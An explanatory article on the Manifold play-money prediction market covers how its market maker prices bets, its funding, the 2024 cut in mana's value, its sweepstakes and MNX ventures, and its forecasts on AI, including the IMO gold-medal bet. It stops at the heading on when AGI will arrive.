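# Manifold: a play-money prediction market and its forecasts about AI

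## What is Manifold, and how does one of its markets work?

Manifold is a website where anyone can post a question about the future and other people bet on the answer, almost always with play money. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021. The play money is called mana (Ṁ). New users start with Ṁ1,000 and can win, earn or buy more, but they cannot turn mana into cash, according to Manifold's FAQ as of April 2026. In 2024 and 2025, the site also had a second currency that paid cash prizes. Questions range from elections and sport to whether a particular user will finish *War and Peace*, and many are about artificial intelligence.

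A prediction market is a place to trade shares in the outcome of an event. A YES share pays 1 unit of money if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a NO share does the opposite. Suppose YES shares in some election result cost 0.50 and you believe the true chance is 60%. You expect each share to pay 0.60 on average, so you buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who believes the chance is 40% has the same reason to buy NO, which pushes the YES price down. The price settles when no one who still has money and interest thinks it is wrong enough to justify another bet. This is why a price of 0.70 is read as a 70% chance.

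Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, prove part of this for a simple form of Manifold's trading rule. They show that even a risk-averse trader does best to buy some YES shares when they believe the probability is above the price, and some NO shares when they believe it is below. Traders with more mana can move the price further, and those who feel sure usually stake more than those who are only leaning. In the post that launched the site, James Grugett saw this as Manifold's advantage over a Twitter poll, because traders who keep losing run short of mana and lose influence. This works only if mana is scarce and people care about it. Play money guarantees neither, so much of Manifold's design is meant to ensure both.

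### The founding idea

Manifold's founders had no background in prediction markets when they pitched the idea to Scott Alexander, who was giving out small grants through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In December 2021, the blog's *ACX Grants Results* announced a $20,000 grant to them. Alexander called existing markets "Lawful Good" and this one the "Chaotic Evil" version, terms from Dungeons & Dragons. Anyone could submit a question, however subjective, and would decide the answer themselves, with no appeal. Alexander saw that this rewarded honest judging, since a good reputation attracts more bettors, but it also rewarded judging honestly for a while and then cheating everyone at once.

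A play-money test version was already running under the name Mantic Markets. The blog had a series on forecasting called Mantic Monday, and the archive entry *Mantic Markets* includes the complaint that the site had "stolen its name from my newsletter". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a second early grant. The team launched the site as Manifold Markets in early 2022, after about two months of building.

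Grugett gave "Will my date with [X] go well?" as an example of a question the new site could host. No committee would approve such a question, and only the asker could settle it. Other platforms chose their questions centrally and insisted on objective criteria, which Grugett thought led them to favor questions that were easy to settle over more useful ones. Play money also let people bet without a credit card. Grugett conceded that a market's creator could be dishonest and that bettors would have no recourse, a problem the site has since partly fixed.

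### From opening to payout

A user might open a yes/no market on whether an AI company will release its next model before July. The user writes the question and the criteria for settling it, picks a closing date, and sets a starting probability between 1% and 99%. In February 2026, opening a yes/no market cost Ṁ50 and a multiple-choice market cost Ṁ25 per answer, according to Manifold's documentation for programmers. The Ṁ50 goes into the market's liquidity pool rather than to Manifold. An automated market maker uses this pool to trade with bettors. It is a program that always offers to buy and sell shares at a price set by a formula, so the first bettor doesn't have to wait for someone who disagrees.

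A plain bet buys shares immediately at the available price. A limit order buys them only if the market reaches a price the trader has set. Manifold gives the example of someone who thinks the chance of humans reaching Mars before 2030 is between 25% and 30%, and so places a limit order for YES at 25% and another for NO at 30%. Ṁ100 buys 400 YES shares at 25%. The matching 400 NO shares cost Ṁ280, because each costs Ṁ0.70 when YES is at 30%. New bets trade against open limit orders first and then against the market maker, so a large NO order at 30% keeps the price from rising any further until other traders have filled it.

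Trading stops at the closing date, but the asker can reopen the market with a later date. Shares pay out when the market is resolved, normally by the asker. Each YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES, and each NO share pays Ṁ1 if it resolves NO. The asker can also resolve to a percentage, which splits the payout (at 70%, a YES share pays Ṁ0.70 and a NO share Ṁ0.30). Resolving a market N/A cancels it. Traders and liquidity providers get their mana back, and anyone who had already sold shares at a profit loses that profit, which can push their balance below zero. By April 2026 only moderators and staff could resolve a market N/A, and the FAQ told askers not to rely on it.

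The same moderators now provide a kind of appeal. Manifold prefers to leave creators in charge, according to its undated rules for moderators. If the answer is obvious and the creator has not bet, commented or opened a market for two weeks, a moderator may resolve the question immediately. An active creator gets a reminder and one day to act. If the criteria turn out to be ambiguous and the creator does not respond, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation; otherwise the market resolves to N/A.

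Moderators need stronger grounds to overturn a creator's decision than to settle an abandoned market. They may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong by the stated criteria, but they must leave alone one that is defensible, "even if poorly". The outcome of a bet therefore depends partly on how the market's creator interprets the question. A creator who gains from an ambiguous call gets a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. For worse cases, Manifold's *Mod Powers* lists separate bans on posting, running markets and trading.

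### How the market maker sets the price

Call the number of YES shares in the pool y and the number of NO shares n. The market maker's rule is to keep the quantity

y^p · n^(1−p)

constant through every trade, where p is a number between 0 and 1 that trading itself does not change. The probability on display is

P = pn / (pn + (1−p)y).

The company calls this rule Maniswap, after the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, whose formula it adapts. Rasooly and Rozzi give the same rule. In *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a user called Eliza quotes the company's explanation of the rule and confirms that yes/no markets still used it in October 2025.

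The second formula follows from the first. One mana is worth one YES share plus one NO share, since exactly one of the pair will pay Ṁ1. When a trader spends a small amount dx on YES, the market maker converts it into dx YES shares and dx NO shares, adds them to the pool, and gives the trader enough YES shares, dq, to restore the constant. That requires p(dx − dq)/y + (1−p)dx/n = 0. Solving for dx/dq, the price per share, gives P.

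For example, if p is 0.5 and the pool holds 100 shares of each kind, the price is 50% and the rule amounts to keeping y times n constant at 10,000. When a trader bets Ṁ50 on YES, the pool briefly holds 150 shares of each kind. The trader then receives 83.3 YES shares, leaving 66.7 in the pool and bringing the product back to 10,000. The average price is 50/83.3, or 0.60, and the new probability is 150/(150 + 66.7), or 69.2%. The trader pays more than the opening price of 0.50 because the price rises with each share bought.

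The same Ṁ50 does very different things in pools of different sizes:

| Shares of each kind in the pool | YES shares bought | Average price | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.0 | 0.67 | 80.0% |
| 100 | 83.3 | 0.60 | 69.2% |
| 1,000 | 97.6 | 0.51 | 52.4% |

Moving the price in the largest of these pools to 69.2% would take Ṁ500, ten times as much as in the pool of 100. The smallest is the pool that a Ṁ50 creation fee provides if nobody adds to it. A newcomer who spent the whole starting balance of Ṁ1,000 there could move the price from 50% to 99.8%, so the probability on a new question with few traders deserves very little weight.

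Anyone can add mana to a pool, but Manifold warns that they should always expect to lose some of it. In the example, if the Ṁ50 bet in the pool of 100 is the only one and the market resolves YES, the trader makes a profit of Ṁ33.3. The pool's remaining 66.7 YES shares pay Ṁ66.7 to whoever put up the original Ṁ100, a loss of Ṁ33.3. If the market had resolved NO, the pool would have gained the trader's Ṁ50. Since traders tend to push prices toward the right answer, the provider usually loses mana to them. According to Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?*, the more correct a market is at resolution, the less liquidity the provider gets back.

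The parameter p lets a market open at a probability other than 50% without leaving shares unused. Under the plain Uniswap rule, someone who opens a market at 33% with Ṁ100 can put 100 YES shares but only 50 NO shares into the pool, since 50/(100 + 50) is a third, and the other 50 NO shares go unused. Setting p to one third lets all 200 shares go into the pool at the same opening price. Yes/no markets have worked this way since March 15, 2022, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*. The earlier system was closer to racetrack betting, where later bets change what earlier ones pay. Buyers now know their payout when they buy.

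Multiple-choice markets never got the full benefit because the company fixed p at 0.5 for them. Eliza works through an example with three answers at 80%, 10% and 10%. When a user adds Ṁ1,000 of liquidity, the pool's value rises by only Ṁ377. The rest, 778 YES shares in the leading answer, is lost to both the user and the company. It can therefore be foolish to subsidize the markets that most need it.

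### What keeps people trading

The simplest incentives are small gifts of mana. Under the April 2026 rules, a user who makes at least one prediction a day gets Ṁ5 on the first day, Ṁ10 on the second, and so on up to Ṁ25 a day for as long as the streak lasts. Users also get Ṁ100 once a week for creating a market and Ṁ1,000 for bringing in a new user.

Traders also compete for status. The site ranks them in seasonal leagues and gives each of them charts of their own accuracy. One successful trader, whom Rasooly and Rozzi quote, called doing well on the site "somewhat of a badge of honour". To keep the rankings fair, Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* excludes coin flips, most questions that only the creator and friends can answer, and questions that can never resolve. It gives "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example of the last kind.

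A more serious problem is that a bet on something that will happen in 2030 ties up mana until then, unless the trader sells early. A trader who sees a price of 90% where it should be 95% may have better uses for the mana, and the price stays wrong. Manifold therefore lends users mana against the positions they hold. Under the April 2026 rules, every user can claim an interest-free loan each day worth 1% to 3% of the value of those positions. Paying members can also take margin loans at 0.03% interest a day (about 11.6% a year if it compounds). Total loans are capped at 100% of a user's equity, meaning the portfolio's value minus existing loans, or 300% for the most expensive membership. Loans on any single market are capped at 5% of equity.

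These rules change often. In *New financial system* (2026), a January post, Manifold first combined the loans with 5% annual interest on open positions, then withdrew the interest, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. Several traders objected in the comments. One argued that capping total loans without paying interest on positions pushes people toward markets that resolve soon. Another, already at the cap, reported seeing a return of more than 5% in a three-year market but having no mana to bet on it. A margin loan would not have helped someone holding to the end, since three years' interest comes to about a third of the amount borrowed. The complaint matters to anyone who reads Manifold's prices on distant events, because traders have the least reason to correct those prices.

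Manifold's terms expressly allow trading bots, and its programming interface lets anyone read markets, place bets and resolve their own questions automatically, at up to 500 requests a minute. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, bots made a large portion of all trades, looking for inefficient prices to exploit. Bots can keep trading without incentives such as streaks and leagues, and they can detect within seconds when two markets on the same question have different prices. Manifold has also published the site's entire code, so a bot's author can check exactly how an order will execute.

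### Conditional markets

A conditional market is about what will happen if some condition holds, such as whether a company's next product will ship on time if it hires a new chief executive. The market resolves YES if the company hires one and the product ships on time, NO if it hires one and the product doesn't, and N/A if it never hires one, in which case everyone gets their mana back.

The refund makes the price a conditional probability. Let X be the condition, Y the event, and c the price of a YES share. The buyer pays c, then receives Ṁ1 if X and Y both happen, nothing if X happens without Y, and c back if X does not happen. The expected profit is P(X) × (P(Y given X) − c), which is zero exactly when c equals the probability of Y given X. Traders therefore have less incentive to correct a wrong price when X is unlikely. If X has a 5% chance, the expected profit from a correction is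 a twentieth of that in an ordinary market, while the mana stays tied up for just as long.

Grugett suggested at the launch that people could open several such markets, one for each option, and pick the option with the best odds. That works only if the condition causes the difference in odds. For example, if the company would hire a new chief executive only after the product had already run late, the conditional price would be low even if the new hire would help. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user called dreev gives the same warning about decision markets, but considers an N/A legitimate if it was announced in the question beforehand.

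Conditional markets on Manifold also have a practical difficulty, because under the April 2026 rules a moderator must agree to cancel the market, or resolve it N/A, if the condition fails. When the company moved in 2024 to take the N/A option away from creators, one creator pointed out, in a comment that appears on Astral Codex Ten, that they had already promised traders an N/A resolution in that case.

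### LK-99

The design had its great success in the summer of 2023. In late July a South Korean team announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature, which would have been a major discovery. Laboratories and amateurs tried to make it, often in public. LK-99 turned out not to be a superconductor, but for a couple of weeks nobody could say with authority whether it was. Manifold had markets on the question, and people began sharing their prices on Twitter as news.

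In its next letter to investors, Manifold reported 5.6 million views and 277,000 unique visitors over 30 days, with a peak of 3,500 daily active users. It said the episode was the largest growth event in the site's history and vindicated the original strategy. Users write the questions, so there were good superconductor markets to promote before the news cycle had properly begun. Visitors from Twitter could start betting at once because the money is play money, and for the same reason the company needed no regulator's approval, unlike its real-money rival Kalshi. Each price swing then gave people something new to post.

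This is the company's own account of its success, written for its investors, and the company acknowledged a gap in it. Manifold had been designed to spread this way from the start, but no earlier market had done so. The company's best guess was that LK-99 was a rare case of a very important question with no credible authority to answer it, and that Manifold's Twitter following had only recently grown large enough to matter. Manifold also had to get visitors to bet. Until a later redesign, the site showed newcomers whatever was trending, and about 40% of those who signed up placed a bet. Manifold told investors that the figure rose to about 70% once the site showed newcomers markets on topics they had picked.

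## Who has paid for Manifold, and what has come out of it?

Manifold is a for-profit company, but charitable funders paid for much of its early work. Astral Codex Ten provided the first $20,000. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, provided $1.5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly backs work on threats to humanity's survival, added more than $340,000 in its funding round for the first half of that year. Private investors also bought shares. In an April 2024 comment on Thunberg's Effective Altruism Forum post *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (2024), Chen wrote that Manifold had last raised money at a valuation of $40 million.

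Users paid for very little of Manifold. By spring 2024, more than two years after the launch, they had bought about $130,000 of mana, according to Stephen Grugett's memo to Manifold's users. A critical forum post, *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, put mana sales at under $10,000 a month and presumed that this did not cover staff costs.

### The charity program

From 2022, users could turn mana into donations. Ṁ100 cost $1, and for every Ṁ100 a user gave up, Manifold sent $1 to a charity of the user's choice. The company wanted people to bet something they valued without breaking US financial law, which had closed earlier real-money markets such as Intrade. The FTX Future Fund approved $500,000 for these donations around April 2022, probably as part of its $1.5 million.

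Manifold gave away far more mana than it sold. Chen called this a "loose monetary policy" of printing mana for bonuses and subsidies to keep people engaged, and compared it to PayPal's early practice of giving every new user $10. This was a problem because, unlike points in a pure game, each free Ṁ100 committed Manifold to giving a charity $1, and a decent trader could expect to turn free mana into more. By April 2024, users held mana worth roughly $1.2 million at the donation rate, while the company had about $1.5 million in the bank. Manifold was on course to pay out over $500,000 in donations, about four times what it had ever earned from selling mana. Most of the donation money came from the grant, which was finite.

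People disagree about how much good the donations did. Thunberg suspected that the grant money would have gone to some charity anyway, and that users were mainly choosing which one. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* raised the same doubt. Chen disagreed because Manifold intended to fund donations itself once the $500,000 ran out. Chen had taken a $100,000 salary in mana on that understanding.

### The 2024 cut in mana's value

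In April 2024, Manifold announced that from May 1 a $1 donation would take Ṁ1,000 instead of Ṁ100. The price of buying mana fell by the same factor. In a memo to users, Grugett wrote that "Manifold isn't working as a business." He argued that real money could rescue the business and reach a much larger audience, but that cash prizes would require the company to treat mana as a debt. He considered cutting the exchange rate the least bad way to make that debt affordable. The new rate would reduce the value of outstanding mana from $1.2 million to $120,000.

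Grugett denied that this was a devaluation. He said that anyone who cared about charity could donate in full before the deadline, even above the program's usual cap of $10,000 a month, and that everyone else would gain the chance to win cash. He also argued that Manifold was not cheating its users, since they were taking out far more than they had put in. He conceded that the change was "absolutely bad vibes" and promised that it would happen only once.

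That defense works for a user who saw the announcement and had mana to spare. Someone with Ṁ10,000 could donate it for $100 in April, then buy the same amount back for $10 in May, which is roughly what Thunberg advised regular donors to do. Someone with the same balance who logged in a week late could give only $10. Manifold offered loans to people whose mana was tied up in long-running markets. One user borrowed the full amount they had invested, to donate immediately and repay by January 2, 2025, on condition that they not sell large positions before May.

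Nathan Young, who had $320 on the site, commented under Thunberg's post to ask why a cut of about 30% would not have been enough, and said the short notice felt like a betrayal. Chen agreed about the notice and thought the whole change was a bad idea. Chen argued that Manifold did not need to hold cash to back every mana because few users cashed out, and that it could sell shares to raise more if necessary.

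A commenter named Jason gave the better answer. He argued that users' past behavior came from a play-money economy where they could take money out only by donating it, and that they might act very differently once they could withdraw cash. If they all tried to withdraw at once, it would probably be because the company was in trouble, and its shares would then be hard to sell. Jason thought Manifold should treat people holding money-like balances as a bank treats depositors. His argument supports Grugett's caution about cash prizes, but it doesn't explain why users got only about a week's warning.

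### Why Chen left

Chen was by then arguing from outside the company, having stepped down on April 2, 2024 and given up unvested shares and the mana salary. Chen announced the departure with a market, *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, due to resolve two years later according to Chen's feelings. Chen explained that the decision was partly due to boredom, because Manifold already let anyone create a prediction market and the remaining work was adjusting the sign-up process and the feed. The company was now aiming for more daily users and another round of investment, and Chen disliked it when the site got people addicted.

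Chen also complained about prediction markets themselves. Chen had hoped groups would use them to make decisions, but Manifold did not use its own markets this way. Chen wrote that a yes/no price carries too little information to guide decisions, and that turning a real question into one with clear criteria takes a lot of work and discards much of what was interesting about it. Chen concluded that Manifold served the niche of "a fun game to bet on the news".

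The last reason was that Chen thought AIs would probably do most betting and forecasting, and that there was not enough time left to build a social network on the scale of Reddit. Grugett, by contrast, told Manifold's investors in January 2025 that cheap AI agents would make it easier to create markets and price them well, and that the business might not need human participants at all.

### Sweepstakes

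Manifold introduced the cash prizes in time for the US presidential election of November 2024, using the legal structure of sweepstakes casinos. US states generally treat a game as gambling when players pay to enter, chance plays a large part and there is a prize. A sweepstake avoids the first condition by giving entries away. KPMG's *Sweepstakes gaming emerging industry primer* (2025) explains that the casinos use one currency for play and another that players can redeem for cash. Players can get the redeemable currency free, for instance by referring a friend or writing in to request it.

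Manifold's redeemable currency was sweepcash. Users got it for verifying their identity, for keeping up a daily streak, and as a "free gift" with certain purchases of mana. Staff picked suitable questions and opened a second market for sweepcash on the same page, with its own trades and prices. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, users could withdraw only sweepcash won when a market resolved, with a minimum of $25. If they got sweepcash as a gift or by selling a position early, they had to win a bet with it first.

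Manifold opened its sweepstakes markets only to adults living in the US, who had to give their legal name, date of birth, phone number and address. It excluded Delaware, Idaho, Michigan, Washington state and Washington, D.C., and capped winnings in New York and Florida at $5,000 per market. The site was founded on the idea that a question's author should judge the answer, but because cash was at stake, staff resolved every sweepstakes market. They preferred yes/no questions with clear criteria and early closing dates.

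Under these rules, users could not exchange mana for sweepcash or money, so the liability that Grugett had tried to contain by cutting mana's value was now in a different currency.

Sweepstakes were attractive because they avoided regulation by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees derivatives. Grugett later told Manifold's investors that the agency's rules had prohibited markets on elections and sports as late as fall 2024, and that sweepstakes were a legally tested way around them. But the rules were already becoming less of an obstacle. In his January letter to investors, Grugett acknowledged that Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange, had performed well during the election season.

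The election also helped Manifold. Grugett reported 4 million views, 100,000 trades and a rise in monthly mana sales from $10,000 to $150,000. Some mana buyers presumably wanted the sweepcash that came with a purchase, so the rise in sales is weak evidence of demand for play money. Grugett was seeking $4 million to $6 million to build a "sportsbook for everything", covering sports, entertainment and news, and to take a share of a global sports betting market he put at $115 billion. Manifold had previously avoided promoting sports because the competition was strong.

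Two months later, on March 6, 2025, Grugett told Manifold's investors that the company had shut down sweepstakes and returned to play money. One reason was that the Trump administration had removed the regulatory barriers, which left established exchanges such as Kalshi in a better position. The more important reason, he wrote, was that people used sweepstakes less than expected. A second currency made the site confusing, and users associated Manifold so strongly with play money that they found it hard to adapt. After the shutdown, new-user conversion and activity on the site had begun to rise for the first time in months, though the improvement had lasted only a few days or weeks, which is too short to prove much.

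Manifold ended its sweepstakes in stages. Before March 1, 2025, traders discussing the shutdown on the site wrote that the company had already stopped issuing sweepcash, but that markets closing on or before March 3 would run and pay out as normal. March 3 is therefore the best date for the end of cash-prize trading. The traders were commenting on a market about whether most American adults would be able to bet real money on Manifold on particular dates. They could not agree on the answer for March 1, and the market's creator planned to cancel that option.

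Manifold might not have kept offering cash prizes for long anyway. California, one of the 46 states where it had offered them, banned sweepstakes casinos from January 1, 2026 (Bain, *WOW Vegas Allowing CA Sweeps Coin Redemptions Until Very Final Minute*, 2025).

The charity program also seems to have ended, and users almost certainly cannot donate mana today. An old copy of Manifold's FAQ, still online, lists donations at Ṁ100 to $1, but it is out of date, since it also lists the starting balance for new users as Ṁ500, half the current amount. The *Sweepstakes FAQ* had already ruled out exchanging mana for money or goods. In May 2026, a Manifold market on the company's next big change of direction listed "adding a major charity program" among the possibilities, which would make little sense if one were running.

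### Recruiting, and a real-money exchange

Grugett now planned to earn money from companies rather than bettors. In the March 2025 letter, he told Manifold's investors that a significant share of active users worked at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Jane Street and Bridgewater. He suggested that technology and finance companies might pay to recruit these users through a job board, or to sponsor forecasting tournaments. Manifold, by then a team of three, would stop seeking a mass audience and try to become the leading site for forecasting AI.

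Grugett made his next attempt at real-money trading through a separate company, MNX, a cryptocurrency-based exchange for contracts on the AI industry. He and Ian Philips, also of Manifold, founded it in fall 2025 and announced it in February 2026. Grugett started it with his own money and a team of one or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of March 2026. In June, DigitalToday reported that MNX had raised $6.4 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Village Global. The round valued MNX at $40 million, the same as Manifold's last reported valuation.

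Grugett told Astral Codex Ten that his reason for starting something new was hedging, which means making a bet that pays out when something else you own loses value. A company that will need to rent a lot of computing power next year could buy a contract that gains if the price rises, to offset the higher bill. Grugett thought that Polymarket and Kalshi already served gamblers and the forecasting site Metaculus already gathered information, which left hedging as the one remaining use of prediction markets that could support a billion-dollar company. AI agents might also make it practical to hedge hundreds of small risks that nobody now has time to analyze.

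Hedging also addresses an old weakness of prediction markets. Informed traders can profit only if someone else loses, and people who know they are losing tend to leave. A hedger may accept a small expected loss year after year, as people do with insurance. It is unclear whether enough AI companies and investors want such insurance, and Grugett himself has called liquidity the biggest challenge for any new exchange.

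On October 13, 2026, MNX launched futures on the valuations of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. The contracts expire at the end of 2027. Larger exchanges already offered perpetual futures on private AI companies. These never expire, and they rely on regular payments between buyers and sellers to keep the price close to that of the underlying asset. Grugett argued that this works badly when the shares rarely trade, because the reference price is stale and easy to manipulate. Traders on MNX can borrow to take positions of up to three times their own funds, and at that limit a one-third fall in the position's value wipes out their stake.

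If a company is still private when its contract expires, MNX will use public valuations from funding rounds, investment funds or sales of existing shares. As a last resort, it can set the price itself under a published review process. BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026) warns that the resulting price could differ from what investors would pay for the shares. Manifold's users accept similar discretion from question writers, but they are not risking borrowed money.

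MNX did not serve US customers in October, although Grugett said it would seek the necessary licenses. The following month, CFTC chair Michael Selig explained that to offer derivatives to ordinary US traders, a blockchain-based exchange must register with the agency or work with a registered exchange (Khatri, *CFTC Chair Selig outlines how Hyperliquid and other onchain venues could enter*, 2026).

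Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* is a play-money version of the MNX contract and links to the real one. On November 18, 2026, it had 104 traders and showed an MNX price that valued Anthropic at $1.739 trillion.

Grugett probably no longer runs Manifold day to day, and no successor has been publicly identified. He signed the March 2025 letter as chief executive, and some reference works still give him that title, but BigGo Finance describes MNX's founders as former Manifold executives and Grugett as an executive at MNX.

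### Manifund

Chen left to work on Manifund, which grew out of the charity program. Its legal entity, Manifold for Charity, is a tax-exempt nonprofit that Manifold's founders set up to pass on traders' donations. Manifund became a separate project when Scott Alexander, after the first ACX Grants, wanted a way to fund good projects without picking the winners himself.

They tried an impact market, an idea that Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed in different forms. Suppose a researcher needs $10,000. Investors provide it and receive impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for whatever good the project does. A year later, a charitable funder decides the results were worth $30,000 and buys the certificates at that price, so the investors triple their money. If the project achieves nothing, they lose it all. The funder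 pays only for success, and the investors, who risk their own money, do the difficult work of predicting which projects will succeed.

Chen and Rachel Weinberg built the first version of the site in under two weeks and ran a round of small forecasting grants for Alexander. They then had little to do for six months while the grantees worked. During that time, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the FTX Future Fund, suggested copying the fund's regranting program and introduced them to a donor in mid-2023.

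In regranting, a donor gives budgets to several people who know a field well, and each can fund projects without asking a committee. This suits AI safety, where a researcher may need a modest sum quickly and a large foundation may not know them. The risk is that regrantors' friendships and blind spots may shape their grants, though Manifund takes applications in public, where others can see and question them. Regranting and this open call for proposals became Manifund's main work, alongside a community space and a software incubator.

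Manifund has since concluded that small impact markets are not worth the complication. Few people can judge early projects as an angel investor does, and coordinating founders, investors and funders takes a lot of effort when the sums are small. A founder can get many of the same benefits by starting an ordinary company, whose shares investors and courts already understand. When Chen offered a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, nobody signed up. Manifund still considers impact markets the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, although its small trials provided no evidence for this. It plans demonstrations with pretend money.

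### Manifest and Manifold Love

Manifold held the first Manifest, a conference on forecasting and prediction markets, in Berkeley, California, in September 2023, and it has taken place every year since. Guests have included the election forecaster Nate Silver, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the founders of Polymarket and Kalshi.

The 2024 conference led to a public dispute over its guest list. The Guardian reported on speakers associated with eugenics and claims of racial differences in intelligence. Critics within the effective altruism movement, which shares many members with the forecasting community, argued that inviting such people made their views more respectable and drove others away. James Grugett replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that Manifest followed the same principle as the website, where anyone can create a market, and that on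 balance it was better not to shut down ideas the organizers might disagree with. The comparison is imperfect because a conference chooses its speakers, and a place on the program is a form of endorsement even if the organizers reject the speaker's views.

By June 2026, attendees at Manifest were worried about the industry's success. Kalshi had just released an advertisement starring the actor Timothée Chalamet, but most of the attendees a reporter asked had not heard of it. *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They're Not Happy About It* (2026) describes attendees as preoccupied with the risks facing prediction markets.

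Manifold Love was a smaller experiment, a dating site where users could bet on which couples would get together. By March 2025 it had become a separate business under Sinclair Chen, a former Manifold developer, and Manifold kept a 10% stake.

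## What do Manifold's markets say about AI, and which of them can be settled?

Traders on Manifold bet on whether OpenAI will file to go public, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and whether AI will kill everyone. A filing to go public is a public record, so anyone can check it. AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, has no agreed definition, so someone has to choose one before the market can pay out. The market on whether AI will kill everyone can't pay out if the answer is yes, because nobody would be left to collect. Some of these prices are therefore much more trustworthy than others, although they look alike on the site.

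### Events that anyone can check

Manifold's *OpenAI (props)* market covers several company events. By May 2026, its traders gave OpenAI an 89% chance of passing $30 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year and a 59% chance of filing for a stock market listing by then. The market had only seven traders, so the 59% reflects few people's opinions. An option on the release of GPT-5.5 or a later model had already resolved YES. The AI that runs the market searches the web, adds options that users suggest and resolves them, which is reasonable when the answer is in a filing or a press release.

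In the Anthropic market linked to MNX, users bet mana on whether MNX's price will rise or fall. On November 18, 2026, those betting on a fall were paying those betting on a rise 0.022% an hour, or about half a percent a day. One user who had read the criteria saw no reason for such a high price. In March, Astral Codex Ten had reported a price of about $550 billion on another exchange, less than a third of MNX's November figure. That price dropped to $475 billion when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, then recovered within a day or two. The chance of the designation lasting was only about 28% on prediction markets.

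Manifold also had ordinary yes/no markets on Anthropic's value, and two of them contradicted each other. Traders gave Anthropic a 4% chance of being worth more than $20 trillion on June 14, 2027, but only a 3% chance of being worth more than $10 trillion. Buying YES on $10 trillion for Ṁ0.03 and NO on $20 trillion for Ṁ0.96 would have guaranteed at least Ṁ1 back for Ṁ0.99, but a 1% gain after seven months is hardly worth the trouble. So even when anyone can check the outcome, a price of 3% may mean little more than "unlikely".

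### The Olympiad market

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for high school students. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for a disagreement about AI that events would soon settle, and they found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the IMO by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put his own probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16%. They bet credibility. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of it because he had given that outcome twice Christiano's probability. If none did, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

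Christiano also wrote in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%.

Chen opened a Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, with a deadline of the end of 2025. About 2,900 people eventually traded on it. In early 2022, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40% and called it a steal, but expected the mana to be locked up for years. Manifold later tried to solve that problem with loans.

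The price rose sharply in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced a system that had reached silver-medal level. Notes on the market's chart attribute a 20-point rise to an article that reported the news early and was then retracted, and a 30-point rise to the announcement itself. The price was around 85% by early 2025 and still 82% on Manifold that spring. By July 12, with time running out, it had fallen to 45%. Traders had pointed out that OpenAI's o3 model did badly on Olympiad problems and that DeepMind's system had taken days on problems that contestants must solve in hours.

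Traders had meanwhile spent a year arguing about what would count. Christiano's forecast was about an AI "built before the IMO" whose problems it attempted. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which might let a system finished that fall attempt the July problems. Some traders thought gold on the 2024 problems should count if the model had never seen them. Christiano replied on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

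Under Chen's rule, the market would resolve YES if either man acknowledged success, even if the other disagreed. This favored YES, since NO traders could win only if neither man acknowledged it. Manifold had also opened a version for sweepcash, but canceled it, apparently in December 2024, after deciding that the criteria were not good enough for cash prizes.

Christiano published detailed terms for the bet three years after the market opened, so early traders had been betting partly on how he would define it. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours, and partial credit did not count. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

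On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. Three former medalists had graded the proofs for OpenAI. The market's price had been about 40% just before the announcement, according to a commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, and it jumped to 93%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts that Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, with official IMO grading. The market resolved YES after Christiano confirmed the result.

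Other markets on the same contest ended differently because of their wording. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on July 29 because both winning models were internal. A trader objected that researchers had since got gold-level answers from a public model. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given it hints, and that anyone who already knows the solutions can steer a model toward them. Polymarket's version depended on announcements from two specific AI mathematics competitions, neither of which Google or OpenAI had won. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, a record of trades in the Polymarket market, lists YES shares trading at a tenth of a cent.

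The result was also weaker evidence about AI than the jump to 93% might suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything a system had managed. Christiano had worried in 2022 that an easy set of problems might let an AI win gold, and had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He lost the bet, but neither company's model solved problem 6, so the result did not contradict his forecast about the hardest problem.

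### When will AGI arrive?

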